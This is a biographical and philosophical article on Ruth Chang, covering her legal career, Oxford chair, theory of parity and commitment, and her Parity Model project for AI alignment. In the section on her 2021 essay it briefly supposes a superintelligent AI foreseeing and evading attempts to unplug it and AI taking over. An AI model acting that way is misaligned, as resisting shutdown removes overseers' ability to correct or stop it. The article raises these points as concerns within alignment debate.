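# Ruth Chang: her path from law to the Oxford Chair of Jurisprudence, her main works and her turn to AI

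## Legal training, the Oxford doctorate, and the posts that led to the Chair

Ruth Chang (born 1963) is an American philosopher and legal scholar who holds the Chair of Jurisprudence (the philosophy of law) at the University of Oxford. Other philosophers know her mainly for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Since 2021 she has argued that designers of artificial intelligence leave this possibility out, so their systems cannot match human values. She and colleagues have proposed a design in which the machine recognises such cases and asks a human to settle them.

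### Law school and four months of practice

Chang received an AB (bachelor of arts) in philosophy from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1985 and a JD, the usual professional degree for American lawyers, from Harvard Law School in 1988. She preferred philosophy as a subject, but on leaving college she could not decide between philosophy and law as careers, as she recalled in *How to Make Hard Choices*, a 2014 public talk. She came from a modest immigrant family, and a life of sitting in armchairs and thinking struck her as extravagant. She listed the reasons for and against each career on a yellow pad and still could not see which was better. Afraid of ending up an unemployed philosopher, she chose law as the safer option.

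She spent four months at a New York firm. In the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Ruth Chang*, an interview of May 2019, she said that she worked for the first three on a death row appeal, which the firm had taken on pro bono. The client received a pardon, which Chang attributed to a friend from her torts class who knew the governor, rather than to her own legal argument. After a senior partner remarked that she had yet to earn the firm a dime, she was moved to a product liability case, defending the maker of a faulty water valve of the kind used to cool nuclear power plants in an emergency. She said she then realised that she could not commit to being a lawyer. A profile from her later employer, Rutgers' *Ruth Chang’s TED talk, ‘How to Make Hard Choices,’ draws 2.1 million*, gives as a further reason that she believed the corporate client was in the wrong. On the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Ruth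 Chang* page, she also mentions medical malpractice cases, which, by her 2019 account, would have to fit into her last few weeks at the firm.

When the interviewer Richard Marshall asked Chang what had made her a philosopher, she gave a shorter account, saying that she had been working as a lawyer and had decided she wanted a 75% pay cut and to make her own copies.

All these accounts come from Chang herself, some twenty-five years after the event. By then she had a theory in which "commitment" is a technical term for putting oneself behind an option and so creating a new reason for it. In the 2014 talk she uses her months as a lawyer as the example of the opposite, which she calls drifting. The story fits the theory very well, and it is reasonable to suspect that the theory has somewhat influenced how she tells it. But there is no doubt that she practised briefly, disliked it, and went back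 to philosophy.

### Oxford and Derek Parfit

Chang went to Oxford to take a DPhil, the university's name for a PhD. While working on it, she taught philosophy as a college lecturer, at Magdalen College in 1990 and at Worcester College in 1990–91. From 1991 she held a junior research fellowship at Balliol College, a fixed-term post for early-career scholars with few duties besides research. She has admitted that she spent one year of it blissfully reading novels. During the same period she held two visiting appointments in the United States, in philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles (1993–94) and in law at the University of Chicago Law School (1994–95), her first post on a law faculty.

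Her supervisor was Derek Parfit, whom many people consider the best moral philosopher in more than a century, according to *Derek Parfit (1942-2017)*, an obituary by his friend and fellow philosopher McMahan (2017). Parfit was largely the reason Chang switched to the topic that made her name. She told the story in the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang, 1997). One day in Parfit's class she raised her hand to offer what she thought was a neat solution to a problem he had posed. By her own account she put it badly, but it resembled an idea Parfit already had. Both had become convinced that "better than", "worse than" and "equally good" do not cover all the ways two things can compare. After they exchanged a few letters, she dropped her original topic and began working with him on incomparability, the question whether some things cannot be compared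 at all.

So the idea had two sources from the start, and Parfit and his student Chang ended up with slightly different versions of it. Parfit called his "imprecise comparability", and nearly twenty years later Chang published an article on how the two notions differ.

Chang submitted her thesis in Michaelmas (autumn) term 1997, at least seven years after she had begun teaching in Oxford. It was exactly 75,000 words long, including the endnotes. She thanked the philosopher Kit Fine for getting her to the deadline. Fine commented on the last two chapters, which contain the case for parity, and made her rewrite a first chapter that she had thought decent. She dedicated the thesis to Parfit and, in the acknowledgements, jokingly used its vocabulary to describe his support as "on a par with what one should not even dare hope for". Her *Selected Publications* lists two later pieces about him and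 his work. "Not Quite a Person", a short reminiscence, opens a 2021 volume on his legacy, and a chapter in the companion volume discusses a puzzle in population ethics that he had left unsolved.

### Rutgers and a wider public

Rutgers hired Chang as an assistant professor of philosophy in 1998 and promoted her to associate professor in 2004 and full professor in 2014. She stayed until 2019. Before arriving, she had edited a collection of essays on incomparability for Harvard University Press. In 2001 she published *Making Comparisons Count*, in which she set out to answer the same two questions as in her thesis.

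She held research fellowships, which free academics from ordinary teaching to work on a project, in six of her twenty-one years there. In 2002–03 she had a Charles Ryskamp fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies, which supports humanities scholars at a fairly early stage. She spent three of the years at ethics centres, 1999–2000 and 2015–16 at Princeton's University Center for Human Values and 2003–04 at Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics. In 2009–10 she was at the National Humanities Center in North Carolina. The center's *Ruth Elizabeth Chang, 2009–2010* lists her project there as a book called *Making It Matter*, about the human will's role in determining a person's values and reasons. In 2016–17 she was at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences as a fellow of the Berggruen Institute, a private foundation and research institute.

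Until 2014 Chang had a successful, conventional academic career and a mostly academic audience. That June, TED, which films short talks by specialists and puts them online, released her "How to Make Hard Choices". In it she used choices between careers, places to live and breakfasts to explain what it is for two options to be on a par. *Ruth Chang* (2014), a profile from the American Philosophical Association's Committee on the Status of Women, put the talk's audience at over a million in the first two weeks. Rutgers counted 2.1 million later that year. *Ruth Chang*, a speaker's page from the Institute of Art and Ideas, gives a figure of over ten million.

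The response surprised her. Rutgers reported that people from all over the world wrote to ask for help with their decisions, including students who could not settle on a subject, lovers who could not decide whom to marry, and some celebrities who wanted advice about their philanthropy. Chang was mostly careful not to tell them what to do, which is consistent with her view that in such cases there is no correct answer to find. She made an exception for a woman who had qualms about leaving an abusive husband, and told her to leave. In Chang's terms, that was an easy choice because one option was plainly better.

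She presented the same ideas in a *New York Times* op-ed the following New Year. In 2016 she won the APA's prize for public philosophy op-eds. In August 2017 the National Endowment for the Humanities, the US government's funding body for the field, granted her $50,400 to write *Making Hard Choices: The Power of Commitment in a World of Reasons* (NEH, 2017). The grant came from its Public Scholar programme, which pays academics to write books for a wide readership. According to Rutgers' *Topics include Aztecs, Thomas Edison, Japanese-American detainees, and philosophy of choice*, the book was meant to help people think about decisions such as whether to be an accountant or an artist, and how much to give to charity. She has also written for the *New Statesman*, and in 2021 she contributed a chapter on how to give philosophy talks to the public.

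On her Oxford Faculty of Philosophy page, Chang says she has also lectured or consulted for the US Navy, the CIA, the World Bank and National Geographic, along with firms in video gaming, pharmaceuticals, head-hunting and finance. She does not separate the lecturing from the consulting or give dates, so readers cannot tell which organisations took her advice and which heard a single talk. The list is better evidence of wide interest in her work on decisions than of any influence on what the organisations did.

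### The Chair of Jurisprudence

Oxford announced on 12 October 2017 that Chang would be its next Professor of Jurisprudence. She took up the post in 2019, the first woman and the first member of a minority to hold it.

The post is a statutory chair, a permanent position that Oxford fills again when it falls vacant. A personal chair, by contrast, is a title given to one scholar, and it lapses when that scholar leaves. According to Leiter Reports (2006), the blog of the American legal philosopher Brian Leiter, Oxford had only two statutory chairs in jurisprudence. The other, the Professorship of the Philosophy of Law, dates from 2006 and is attached to Balliol. Each comes with a professorial fellowship, which makes the professor a member of a particular college while they hold the chair. Chang's fellowship is at University College.

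The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Some history* traces the Chair of Jurisprudence to 1869, when the university created it to attract Sir Henry Maine, who wrote *Ancient Law*. "Jurisprudence" then covered any study of law that applied across different places and times, and the five professors after Maine were legal historians, comparative lawyers and commentators on legal texts. The chair's philosophical reputation began only with H. L. A. Hart in 1952. Hart was a philosophy tutor who had practised as a barrister before the war, and he was elected by a slender majority, having published one article and one book review in the field. His lectures for undergraduates became *The Concept of Law*, which explains law as a system of social rules and holds that a rule can be valid law without being just.

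Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded Hart in 1969, became known for attacking that view. He argued that judges rely on moral principles as well as rules, so nobody can say what the law is without some moral judgment. Much of the legal philosophy of the following decades was an argument between these two positions. John Gardner, who held the chair from 2000, had views closer to Hart's and did much of his best-known work on the philosophy of criminal law. He left the chair in 2016 for a research fellowship at All Souls College and died in 2019.

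Leiter Reports' *Chang from Rutgers to Oxford* (2017) called Chang's appointment surprising because, unlike the three previous holders of the Chair, she did not work in jurisprudence, though she had a law degree. As Leslie Green prepared to leave the other statutory chair, Leiter Reports (2021) listed the choice of a moral philosopher among the losses to the senior ranks of Oxford jurisprudence, along with Gardner's death, Green's departure and another professor's move towards administrative law. The worry was partly practical, since the professors are mainly responsible for supervising graduate students.

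In her Oxford Faculty of Law interview, a few months after she arrived, Chang complained that people often take jurisprudence to mean either a continuation of the debate between Hart and Dworkin or philosophy "applied" to law. She called those investigations important but said the subject has always been wider, taking in moral, political and social philosophy too. She hoped it would become the place where all of these meet. The faculty's own history now ends with almost the same definition.

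The chair's history partly supports her. For its first eighty years nobody expected the professor to be a philosopher of law, and Hart came from philosophy having published almost nothing on the subject. But Hart then worked on it for sixteen years, and Leiter's objection is about what the professor works on after being appointed. The evidence on that is mixed. Chang takes doctoral students in law and politics as well as philosophy. She edited *Conversations in Philosophy, Law, and Politics* (2024) with the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan, and a handbook on legal argumentation (2025) with four other scholars. Her own articles since 2019 are nearly all about reasons, rationality and choice, with law as one application among several.

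### Honours since the appointment

The members of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her to join them in 2021, and the academy's profile, *Ruth E. Chang*, gives her specialty as philosophy. She spent 2022–23 as a fellow of The New Institute in Hamburg, in a programme on social and economic change, and 2023–24 at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study. The Wissenschaftskolleg's *Ruth Chang, DPhil* gives her project there as *Making It Matter*, the same title as her project in North Carolina fourteen years earlier. Neither that book nor the one the NEH funded is on the list of selected publications on Chang's website, which has entries up to 2024. Her full-length account of commitment is long delayed, and readers have to piece her view together from articles.

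In April 2026 she gave the Donnellan Lectures at Trinity College Dublin, in which a philosopher develops one problem over several evenings. The series dates from 1794, and past speakers include Martha Nussbaum, Richard Rorty and David Chalmers. Trinity announced Chang's lectures as *Hard Choices in Life, Law, and LLMs*, a title that joined the three parts of her career (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots). On the first evening she asked what justifies a person's being in one choice situation and not another. For example, someone may be deciding whether to read on or make a cup of tea when they could have been deciding between two charities. Theories of rational choice usually start only after the options have been set.

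The second lecture came closest to the debate among her predecessors. In a hard case, statutes and precedents do not seem to determine what a judge should decide. On one standard account, Dworkin's, a single correct answer exists and the judge has to discover it. On the other, close to Hart's, the law has run out and the judge must look outside it or simply stipulate an answer. Chang rejected both and argued that legal reasoning continues where the rules give no answer, and that judges develop the law's rational structure in deciding such cases. Trinity College Dublin (2026) reported a strong audience on all three nights, including the last, when she spoke about hard choices in AI.

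## Her main works: parity, hard choices and commitment

Nearly all of Chang's work outside AI starts from her rejection of what she calls the trichotomy thesis, the assumption that if two things are comparable, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Standard economic models of choice depend on this assumption, and most philosophers have accepted it without argument. In her publications from 1997 to 2005, Chang mainly argues that there is a fourth possibility. Since 2009 she has focused more on what a person should do when it arises.

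### Incommensurable and incomparable

The title of the volume Chang edited, *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), contains two words that philosophers often use for the same thing but that Chang separates. Two things are incommensurable when no common unit measures both, an idea that goes back to the Pythagoreans' discovery that the side and diagonal of a square have no such unit. They are incomparable when no relation ranks them. As she explained to Marshall, no unit measures the value of both writing the Great American Novel and eating a slice of pizza, yet the novel could still be better. Her usage has not become standard. In the collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz agree that her usage fits the history of the word, but they use "incommensurability" for every case in which the three usual relations seem to fail.

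Incomparability worries Chang much more. She thinks a choice is justified only if there is some truth about how the options compare, so if options were often incomparable, people would often be choosing without reason. In *Making Comparisons Count* (2001) she argued that options are rarely incomparable, however different they are. She leaves room for exceptions, though some speaker biographies misreport her view as "never". One exception may be the choice in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother must decide which of her two children to save from the Nazis.

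She also holds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she points out that "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete until we know whether it is about chess, spelling or creativity. She calls the missing part a covering consideration. For a choice of job it might be "goodness as a career", which may just be a list of what matters, such as pay, interest and time for family. The covering consideration must stay the same throughout an argument, or we could mistake a change of standard for a failure of comparison.

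### The small-improvement argument

Chang's first step is to show that the three usual relations sometimes all fail. In her interview with Marshall she used a career in law and one in skydiving:

1. Someone judges that neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with a $100 raise is better than the same career without it.
3. The law career with the raise is still not better than skydiving.
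4. If the original careers had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than the other, and the raise would have settled the matter. It did not, so they were not equally good.

Ronald de Sousa published a version of this argument in 1974, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz later made it well known. Both concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang accepts the four steps but not that conclusion.

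Chang disputes the obvious objection that one career is better, or the two are equal, and the person cannot tell. She gives an example where such ignorance is hard to believe. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds neither nicer. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would be nicer than the first cup of tea but not nicer than the coffee. If the question is only which tastes better to the drinker now, the drinker seems to have all the facts. Chang admits that a sceptic could accept this and still blame ignorance when the choice is between careers. For those cases, she imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither is more talented. She says the committee has evidence for this conclusion and doesn't merely lack evidence that one is more talented.

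Chang also gives a version of the argument that needs no judgment about a particular pair. It starts with a law career so well paid that it is better than a skydiving career, then cuts the salary a dollar at a time until law is worse. If one dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, there must be a salary in between at which law is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse. Those two law careers differ by only one dollar, which contradicts the assumption, so the law and skydiving careers can't be equally good either. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but a determined sceptic will reject the assumption and say that law overtakes skydiving at an exact salary, though nobody can know what it is. That is hard to believe about careers, and I think most readers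 will side with Chang.

### The chaining argument

Chang still has to show that the options are comparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth.

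Chang accepts that the principle can fail when a rule forbids trading one thing off against another. For example, if we refuse to weigh one person's welfare against another's, a state of affairs that gives two people 10 and 9 is incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. Raising the 9 in the second to 10 makes it better than the first, so a small change makes the two comparable. She therefore applies the argument only where people can balance the relevant respects against each other.

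A more serious difficulty is that the argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. The paradox depends on the vagueness of "heap". Chang replied that "comparable" seems to be all or nothing, though she was not sure this settled the question. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that her reply fails and that the argument does depend on vagueness.

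Chang also argues that if the three usual relations definitely fail to hold between two things, and it is unclear whether the two are comparable, a fourth relation must at least be possible. This works for Michelangelo himself, but her opponent can place the vagueness lower in the chain, among sculptors where it is unclear whether Mozart is better, and insist that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart. The chaining argument is the weakest part of her case, and without it the small-improvement argument supports Raz's conclusion.

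### What parity is

Both arguments work by elimination, so neither shows much about what the fourth relation is. Erik Carlson, a Swedish philosopher who has tried to define parity in terms of "better than", called Chang's early account of it "sketchy". She gave a fuller one in *Hard Choices* (2017), where she starts from the difference in value between two things and considers whether it favours one of them and whether it is greater than zero.

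| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour one? | Is it greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse | Yes, B | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

For Chang, two things are on a par when they are very different in kind but "in the same neighborhood" of value overall. Lemon sorbet and apple pie may be on a par in tastiness, while a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie. She concedes that people can dispute where a neighborhood begins and ends. Parfit's "imprecise comparability", by contrast, keeps the three familiar relations (better, worse and equal) and allows each to be rough.

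Unlike equality, parity is irreflexive (nothing is on a par with itself) and not transitive. Pie with whipped cream may be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, yet pie with cream is better than plain pie. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), Chang applies parity to population ethics. She uses it to resist Parfit's chain of reasoning from a smaller population of very happy people to the conclusion that an enormous one with lives barely worth living would be better.

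A coin flip will do for choosing between equally good options but not, Chang says, between options on a par. When two options are equally good, a person loses nothing of value by getting one rather than the other. Two careers on a par offer very different goods, and a person who tosses a coin ignores that difference.

### Gert's ranges

In a 2004 reply to Chang, Joshua Gert tried to explain her cases without a fourth relation. As Chang describes his proposal in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), a thing's value is a range of numbers that reflects how strongly a person may reasonably prefer it. One thing is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. If the ranges overlap, neither choice is a mistake, and this can remain true after one of the things is slightly improved.

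Chang answered first that explaining parity in other terms does not get rid of it. Red can be defined by the wavelength of light and is still a colour, like blue. She then objected to the rule itself because, under it, two things with identical ranges never count as equally good, though anything is as good as itself. The rule also fails to allow for small improvements. If one meal has the range 3 to 5 and another 2 to 4, an improved version of the first is better only if its range starts above 5, which makes it better than the second meal too.

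She proved that, given some modest assumptions, only one rule for ranges allows parity: two things are on a par when one range extends beyond the other at both ends. But this rule also fails. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are all on a par. Their ranges must then sit one inside another, so anything better than both the juice with the widest range and the juice with the narrowest is also better than the one in between. Yet for any two of the juices, a cocktail of them might be better than either alone without being better than the third. Chang concluded that no model using ranges can represent parity.

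Chang won the argument about ranges, but Andersson and Herlitz describe how Wlodek Rabinowicz developed Gert's underlying idea without them. On his account, two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Chang has said she is sympathetic to this approach.

### Broome and vagueness

John Broome's objection has been more influential. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), an essay in the volume Chang edited, he compares an adventurous career with a series of secure ones that differ only in pay. The best-paid secure jobs are better than the adventurous career and the worst-paid are worse. For jobs in the middle, Chang would say it is false that either career is better. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

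Broome's argument concerns the edges of this middle zone. A sharp boundary is hard to believe in, so we can imagine a job on a blurred upper edge. It is false that the adventurous career is better than this job, but not quite false that the job is better than the adventurous career. Broome argues that this slight advantage is enough to make the job better, because if we had to award a prize to one of the two, we would know which should get it. But if the job is better, it is not on a blurred edge. A zone in which neither option is better could therefore have only sharp edges. If we find those incredible, we should conclude that the whole zone is vague.

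Broome no longer thinks that the principle behind this argument always holds. In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, he accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers any large country to any small one for a holiday and has no other preferences about size. France is a borderline case of a large country. The principle implies that France is definitely large when applied to France and Ireland, but definitely not large when applied to France and China. Broome replies that such cases are contrived and that the principle may still hold for ordinary ones. The vagueness view also does not depend on the principle, since Elson defends that view without it in *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017).

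Chang's main reply is that we can settle a borderline case by decree, but not a hard comparison. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can agree to call him bald, and that settles the matter. But if we decree that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the question of which is better remains open. She says the difference does not depend on high stakes, because a teacher who decrees that one child's finger painting is more beautiful than another's has not settled that question either.

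This is a good point against the idea that hard choices are merely a problem about words. It is less effective against someone who thinks vagueness about value differs from vagueness about baldness. Chang says such a person must explain the difference, which is fair, but accepting parity also means accepting something unfamiliar. By her count, most writers on the subject favour some form of indeterminacy, usually vagueness.

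### Commitment

If options are on a par and a coin flip is inappropriate, the chooser needs another way to decide. Chang's answer is hybrid voluntarism, a theory she developed in papers of 2009 and 2013 and applied to such cases in *Hard Choices*. On this view, some reasons are given to us by facts outside the will, such as a job's good pay. When the given reasons are on a par, a person can create a further reason by committing to some feature of one option. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy gains a new reason to be a philosopher, and may then have more reason to do that than to be a lawyer. Someone else with the same options might commit to the security of law and have most reason to be a lawyer.

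A commitment in this sense needs nobody else to accept it, and a person can withdraw it a moment later, so it differs from a promise. It need not be conscious. The alternative is to drift, as Chang says she did into law, taking an option because it is safe or would please one's parents. "Law schools are populated with drifters," she writes. Drifting is not irrational, because the given reasons do not favour the other option, but the drifter passes up a chance to shape who they are.

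Marshall asked whether this made her a closet existentialist, and she said that in a way it did. Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. In Chang's reading of Sartre, there are no reasons or values before the choice, so the student just has to pick an option. Chang holds that the mother's need and the fight against the occupation are both real reasons, whatever the student decides, and that the will plays a part only if they are on a par. She also disagrees with Kantians who trace all practical reasons to the will and then have to explain why it cannot create a reason to commit murder. In *3 Dogmas of Normativity* (2023), she contrasts her "Activist View" of rational agency with the usual "Passivist" view, in which a rational person only discovers reasons and responds to them.

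Chang has changed her view of how one choice limits the next. Suppose someone gives up a banking career for interior design, and later gives up design for the same banking career without the year-end bonus. If design is on a par with both, each move seems permissible, but the person ends up worse off than at the start. In 2005 Chang held that the first choice rules out the second. By 2022, in her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, she thought both could be rational, because people are entitled to change direction even if it leaves them somewhat worse off, although an earlier commitment may still rule out a later switch. She uses this as an objection to Broome, whose view implies that anyone who makes both moves has made a mistake. The objection relies on a view of hard choices that she did not hold in 2005, and it will persuade few people who do not already share that view.

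Reasons that people create by committing to an option can seem arbitrary. Chang agrees that no reason guides a person to commit to one option over another, which raises the question of why committing is any better than tossing a coin. She answers that a commitment changes the person's reasons, whereas a coin toss does not. This answer works only if commitments do create reasons. She argues that to commit is to will something to be a reason, and that this presupposes that one can succeed, much as giving a word a new meaning does. But people can presuppose that something works when it does not, as someone casting a spell does.

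The other complaint is that the power to create reasons is too easy to use. Chang limits it to cases where the given reasons are on a par, which answers the worry that someone could justify murder by committing to it. The limit does not explain how a reason can have much force if the person who created it can cancel it at will, or how anyone could tell an unconscious commitment from drifting. Her account may also count the same thing twice, a charge she makes against Raz. He says that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose it over a banana when the two are incomparable. She objects that the want either already counted when the two were compared or was never relevant. A critic could say the same about intellectual excitement, which was among the attractions of philosophy before anyone committed to it. Chang would reply that one fact can supply two reasons if they have different sources,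 one in the world and the other in the will. That reply depends on the will being a source of reasons, which her critics doubt.

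## How she came to write and speak about AI, from 2021 to 2026

Other people applied Chang's ideas to AI before she wrote about it. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz used her concepts of parity and commitment to describe the decisions developers make when they design, train and deploy a system. Their main case was Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with public arrest photos. It wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a risky use.

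Dobbe and colleagues thought the two sides meant different things by "safe". Amazon meant that the software did what its business customers had agreed to, and the ACLU meant that it protected anyone it might misidentify. No numerical threshold could settle which meaning should count, so they called for giving affected people ways to object at every stage of development.

This borrows from Chang rather loosely. Her theory concerns a single person or authority weighing options, and *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later version of the paper, acknowledges that it applies the idea to a setting with many stakeholders. But groups can clash over a system even when one option is plainly better, so their conflict need not be a hard choice in Chang's sense. The 2019 version also treats the matter as a problem of vagueness, while Chang has long argued that parity is different from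 vagueness.

### A reply to Cass Sunstein

Chang's first public remarks on AI seem to date from October 2020, four months before the essay usually treated as her starting point. She was commenting on a talk by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. TORCH's *Ethics in AI Colloquium with Cass Sunstein* describes his subject as "noise", meaning variation between judgments that ought to be identical, such as different sentences for the same crime. Sunstein defended algorithms by arguing that they remove noise.

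In the Oxford Podcasts recording *Algorithms Eliminate Noise*, Chang replied that nobody can identify noise without first deciding which differences between cases matter. She said that a parent who forbids a teenager to stay out late during a pandemic, but allows it three weeks later when infections are falling, is not being inconsistent. She made the same point about bail. The algorithms Sunstein admired predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime, but a good judge might also consider whether a man who has informed on his gang would be safe on the streets.

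Sunstein answered that in the relevant studies judges saw the same case, and that researchers had found no sign that considerations like hers explained why the judges differed. His argument about bail was stronger, but Chang's more general point did not depend on bail. She wanted to limit algorithms to "computationally tractable" problems, in which numbers can adequately represent the relevant factors and how they weigh against one another. She thought most problems people care about, including whether a new mother should go back to work, are not like that.

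### The *New Statesman* essay

Chang (2021) set out a fuller position in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, published in the *New Statesman* on 16 February 2021. She begins with common fears that AI will become far more intelligent than people, that it will entrench injustice, and that people will hand over so many decisions that they forget how to make good ones. She thinks the simple remedies would fail. A very intelligent system would foresee an attempt to unplug it, and an order not to harm humans is little use until someone has defined harm. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid a fox and exposes its passenger to a slight risk of death, has it harmed the passenger? She concludes that the best way to control AI is value alignment, which means making its behaviour fit human values.

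In her view, AI designers misunderstand those values in three ways. They put values on a single scale, like lengths or weights, though no unit measures both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn. They assume the trichotomy, which leaves out options on a par. They also assume that values are already there to be found, when people partly create them by choosing, for example, to give up fancy meals to use their artistic talents, or to accept a life of drudgery to have a big house and garden.

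Her argument depends mostly on the second complaint. By her own distinction between incommensurable and incomparable options, the lack of a common unit would not by itself stop a machine from ranking options correctly. The third complaint depends on her account of commitment, which is disputed.

Her main opponent in the essay is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who wants to build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it by observing them. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a later talk in which Russell explained the idea as an "assistance game". The human and the machine have the same goal, but the machine does not know what that goal is. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions, seek permission and let the human switch it off.

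Chang calls Russell's idea ingenious but says it treats alignment as a problem of missing knowledge. If human values do not fit the structure of an algorithm, even an omniscient God could not build a machine faithful to them. She adds that observing people will not reveal their commitments, which are internal acts of will. Someone who has committed to law and someone who has drifted into it may well behave the same way at the office. Russell's machine would ask questions, so it could learn of commitments people have already made. Her reply is stronger for commitments they have yet to make, which the machine could not learn of by asking.

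The essay ends with three possible paths. The best is for philosophers and computer scientists to design AI that respects all three features of human values, so that people could safely hand many decisions to it. If that proves impossible, AI should serve only as an enhanced calculator and make no decisions for people. The third path, which she thought the world was already taking, is to let AI decide by values that are not human values and hope that the benefits outweigh the risks. She expected people to misjudge that trade-off, which could let AI take over the world.

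Chang's argument about parity does not support so large a fear. A machine that wrongly ranks one good career above another has made a mistake about value, but Chang does not explain how such mistakes would lead to a takeover. She later played down the danger herself. When Yeoh (2024), in the podcast *Ruth Chang*, asked whether people worry too much or too little about existential risks, including rogue AI, she called the subject "very sexy" but "way off" and said she would rather see more work on immediate problems. Some alignment researchers did read the essay, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists it beside her academic work.

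### From the essay to a research programme

By 2024 Chang was trying the collaboration she had called for. She told Yeoh that AI was probably the most important application of her theory in the near future, but that no computer scientist would listen to a philosopher who did not speak their language. So she had persuaded Kit Fine, who had helped her finish her thesis, to work on a mathematical model.

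On 18 June 2024 she gave a colloquium in Berlin called "The Parity Model: Putting Humans in the Loop", apparently the first public use of that name for her proposed design. She wrote in her abstract for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin that the model's mathematics uses "approximate differences and approximate quotients" to make values computationally tractable outside the traditional framework of decision theory. This was a change from 2020, when she had given the intractability of values as a reason to keep algorithms away from them.

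She also became less attracted to the idea of restricting AI to the role of a calculator. Later in 2024 Oxford University Press published *AI Morality*, a collection of essays for general readers edited by the philosopher David Edmonds. In the final chapter, "Human in the Loop!", Chang considers but rejects a strict ban on machines that decide in place of people. She doubts that any government could enforce one worldwide, and she notes that algorithms already choose the news people read and decide who qualifies for a mortgage. She would rather put the effort into making such machines useful and safe.

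Chang expects machines to make many decisions for us and wants people to step in when the options are on a par. A reviewer for the Church Times (2024) called the chapter very thoughtful but made her sound more cautious than she is, taking its message to be that we should not leave final decisions to machines.

On 13 February 2025 she gave a talk at the Institute for Ethics in AI called "Two Mistakes in AI Design?", in which two mistakes replaced the three earlier misreadings. The first, which was new, was "values proxy", the assumption that a system can pursue a value through some measurable stand-in across many circumstances. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, gives Chang's example of a hiring algorithm that looks for the best candidate by matching CVs with those of current staff, and so marks down people who do not resemble them. The second mistake was the neglect of hard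 choices. Chang no longer listed the complaint about a common unit separately, and she now treated the creation of values as part of what people do when they face a hard choice.

The new list was easier to present to engineers. Many already worry about systems that do what their designers asked for rather than what the designers wanted, a problem Russell often describes. Two weeks after her talk, Chang hosted him at the same institute, where he presented his assistance games. In April she gave a talk titled "Aligning AI with Human Values: A Proposal" to the Legal Theory Workshop at the University of California, Los Angeles.

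### The grant and the prototypes

In 2025, Chang and Nick Hawes, a roboticist who directs the Oxford Robotics Institute, won a Systemic AI Safety grant from the British government for a project called "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". The UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *Strengthening AI resilience*, lists it among 20 projects chosen from over 300 applications. Each project received up to £200,000, and the AI Security Institute expected results over the next 12 months.

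According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the rest of the team were Fine, Luigi Bonassi (a postdoctoral engineering researcher), James Wilson (an engineer at Dyson), Oishi Deb (a specialist in benchmarking), Lukang Guo (an engineering student) and Sian Gooding (of Google DeepMind). Most of them came from engineering or computing, so Chang had found the technical partners that her 2021 essay called for. The faculty describes the project as a relatively modest, one-year effort using "toy" models, simplified versions for trying out an idea.

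Recruitment was one test case, where Chang thinks rule-based systems might work well because programmers can write the criteria for a good candidate into them. When two differently qualified candidates are on a par, the system flags the choice and the hiring committee says what matters most in that situation. The committee's answer affects both the appointment and how the algorithm works afterwards.

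The team was also prototyping an app based on large language models for people facing hard choices of their own. A user would describe a decision, and the app would work out whether it was a hard choice in Chang's sense, go through the values at stake and draw out commitments that might settle it. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* quotes Hawes as saying that something like this is needed because more and more people consult AI about life-changing decisions, but its makers did not design it to engage with the nuances of such questions.

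The app resembles an automated answer to the letters Chang received after her TED talk. Its last step, in which users commit to an option, may be the difficult one. Chang told Yeoh that most people who write to her about a hard choice are not in a position to commit to either option, and that she advises them to try one and see whether they can.

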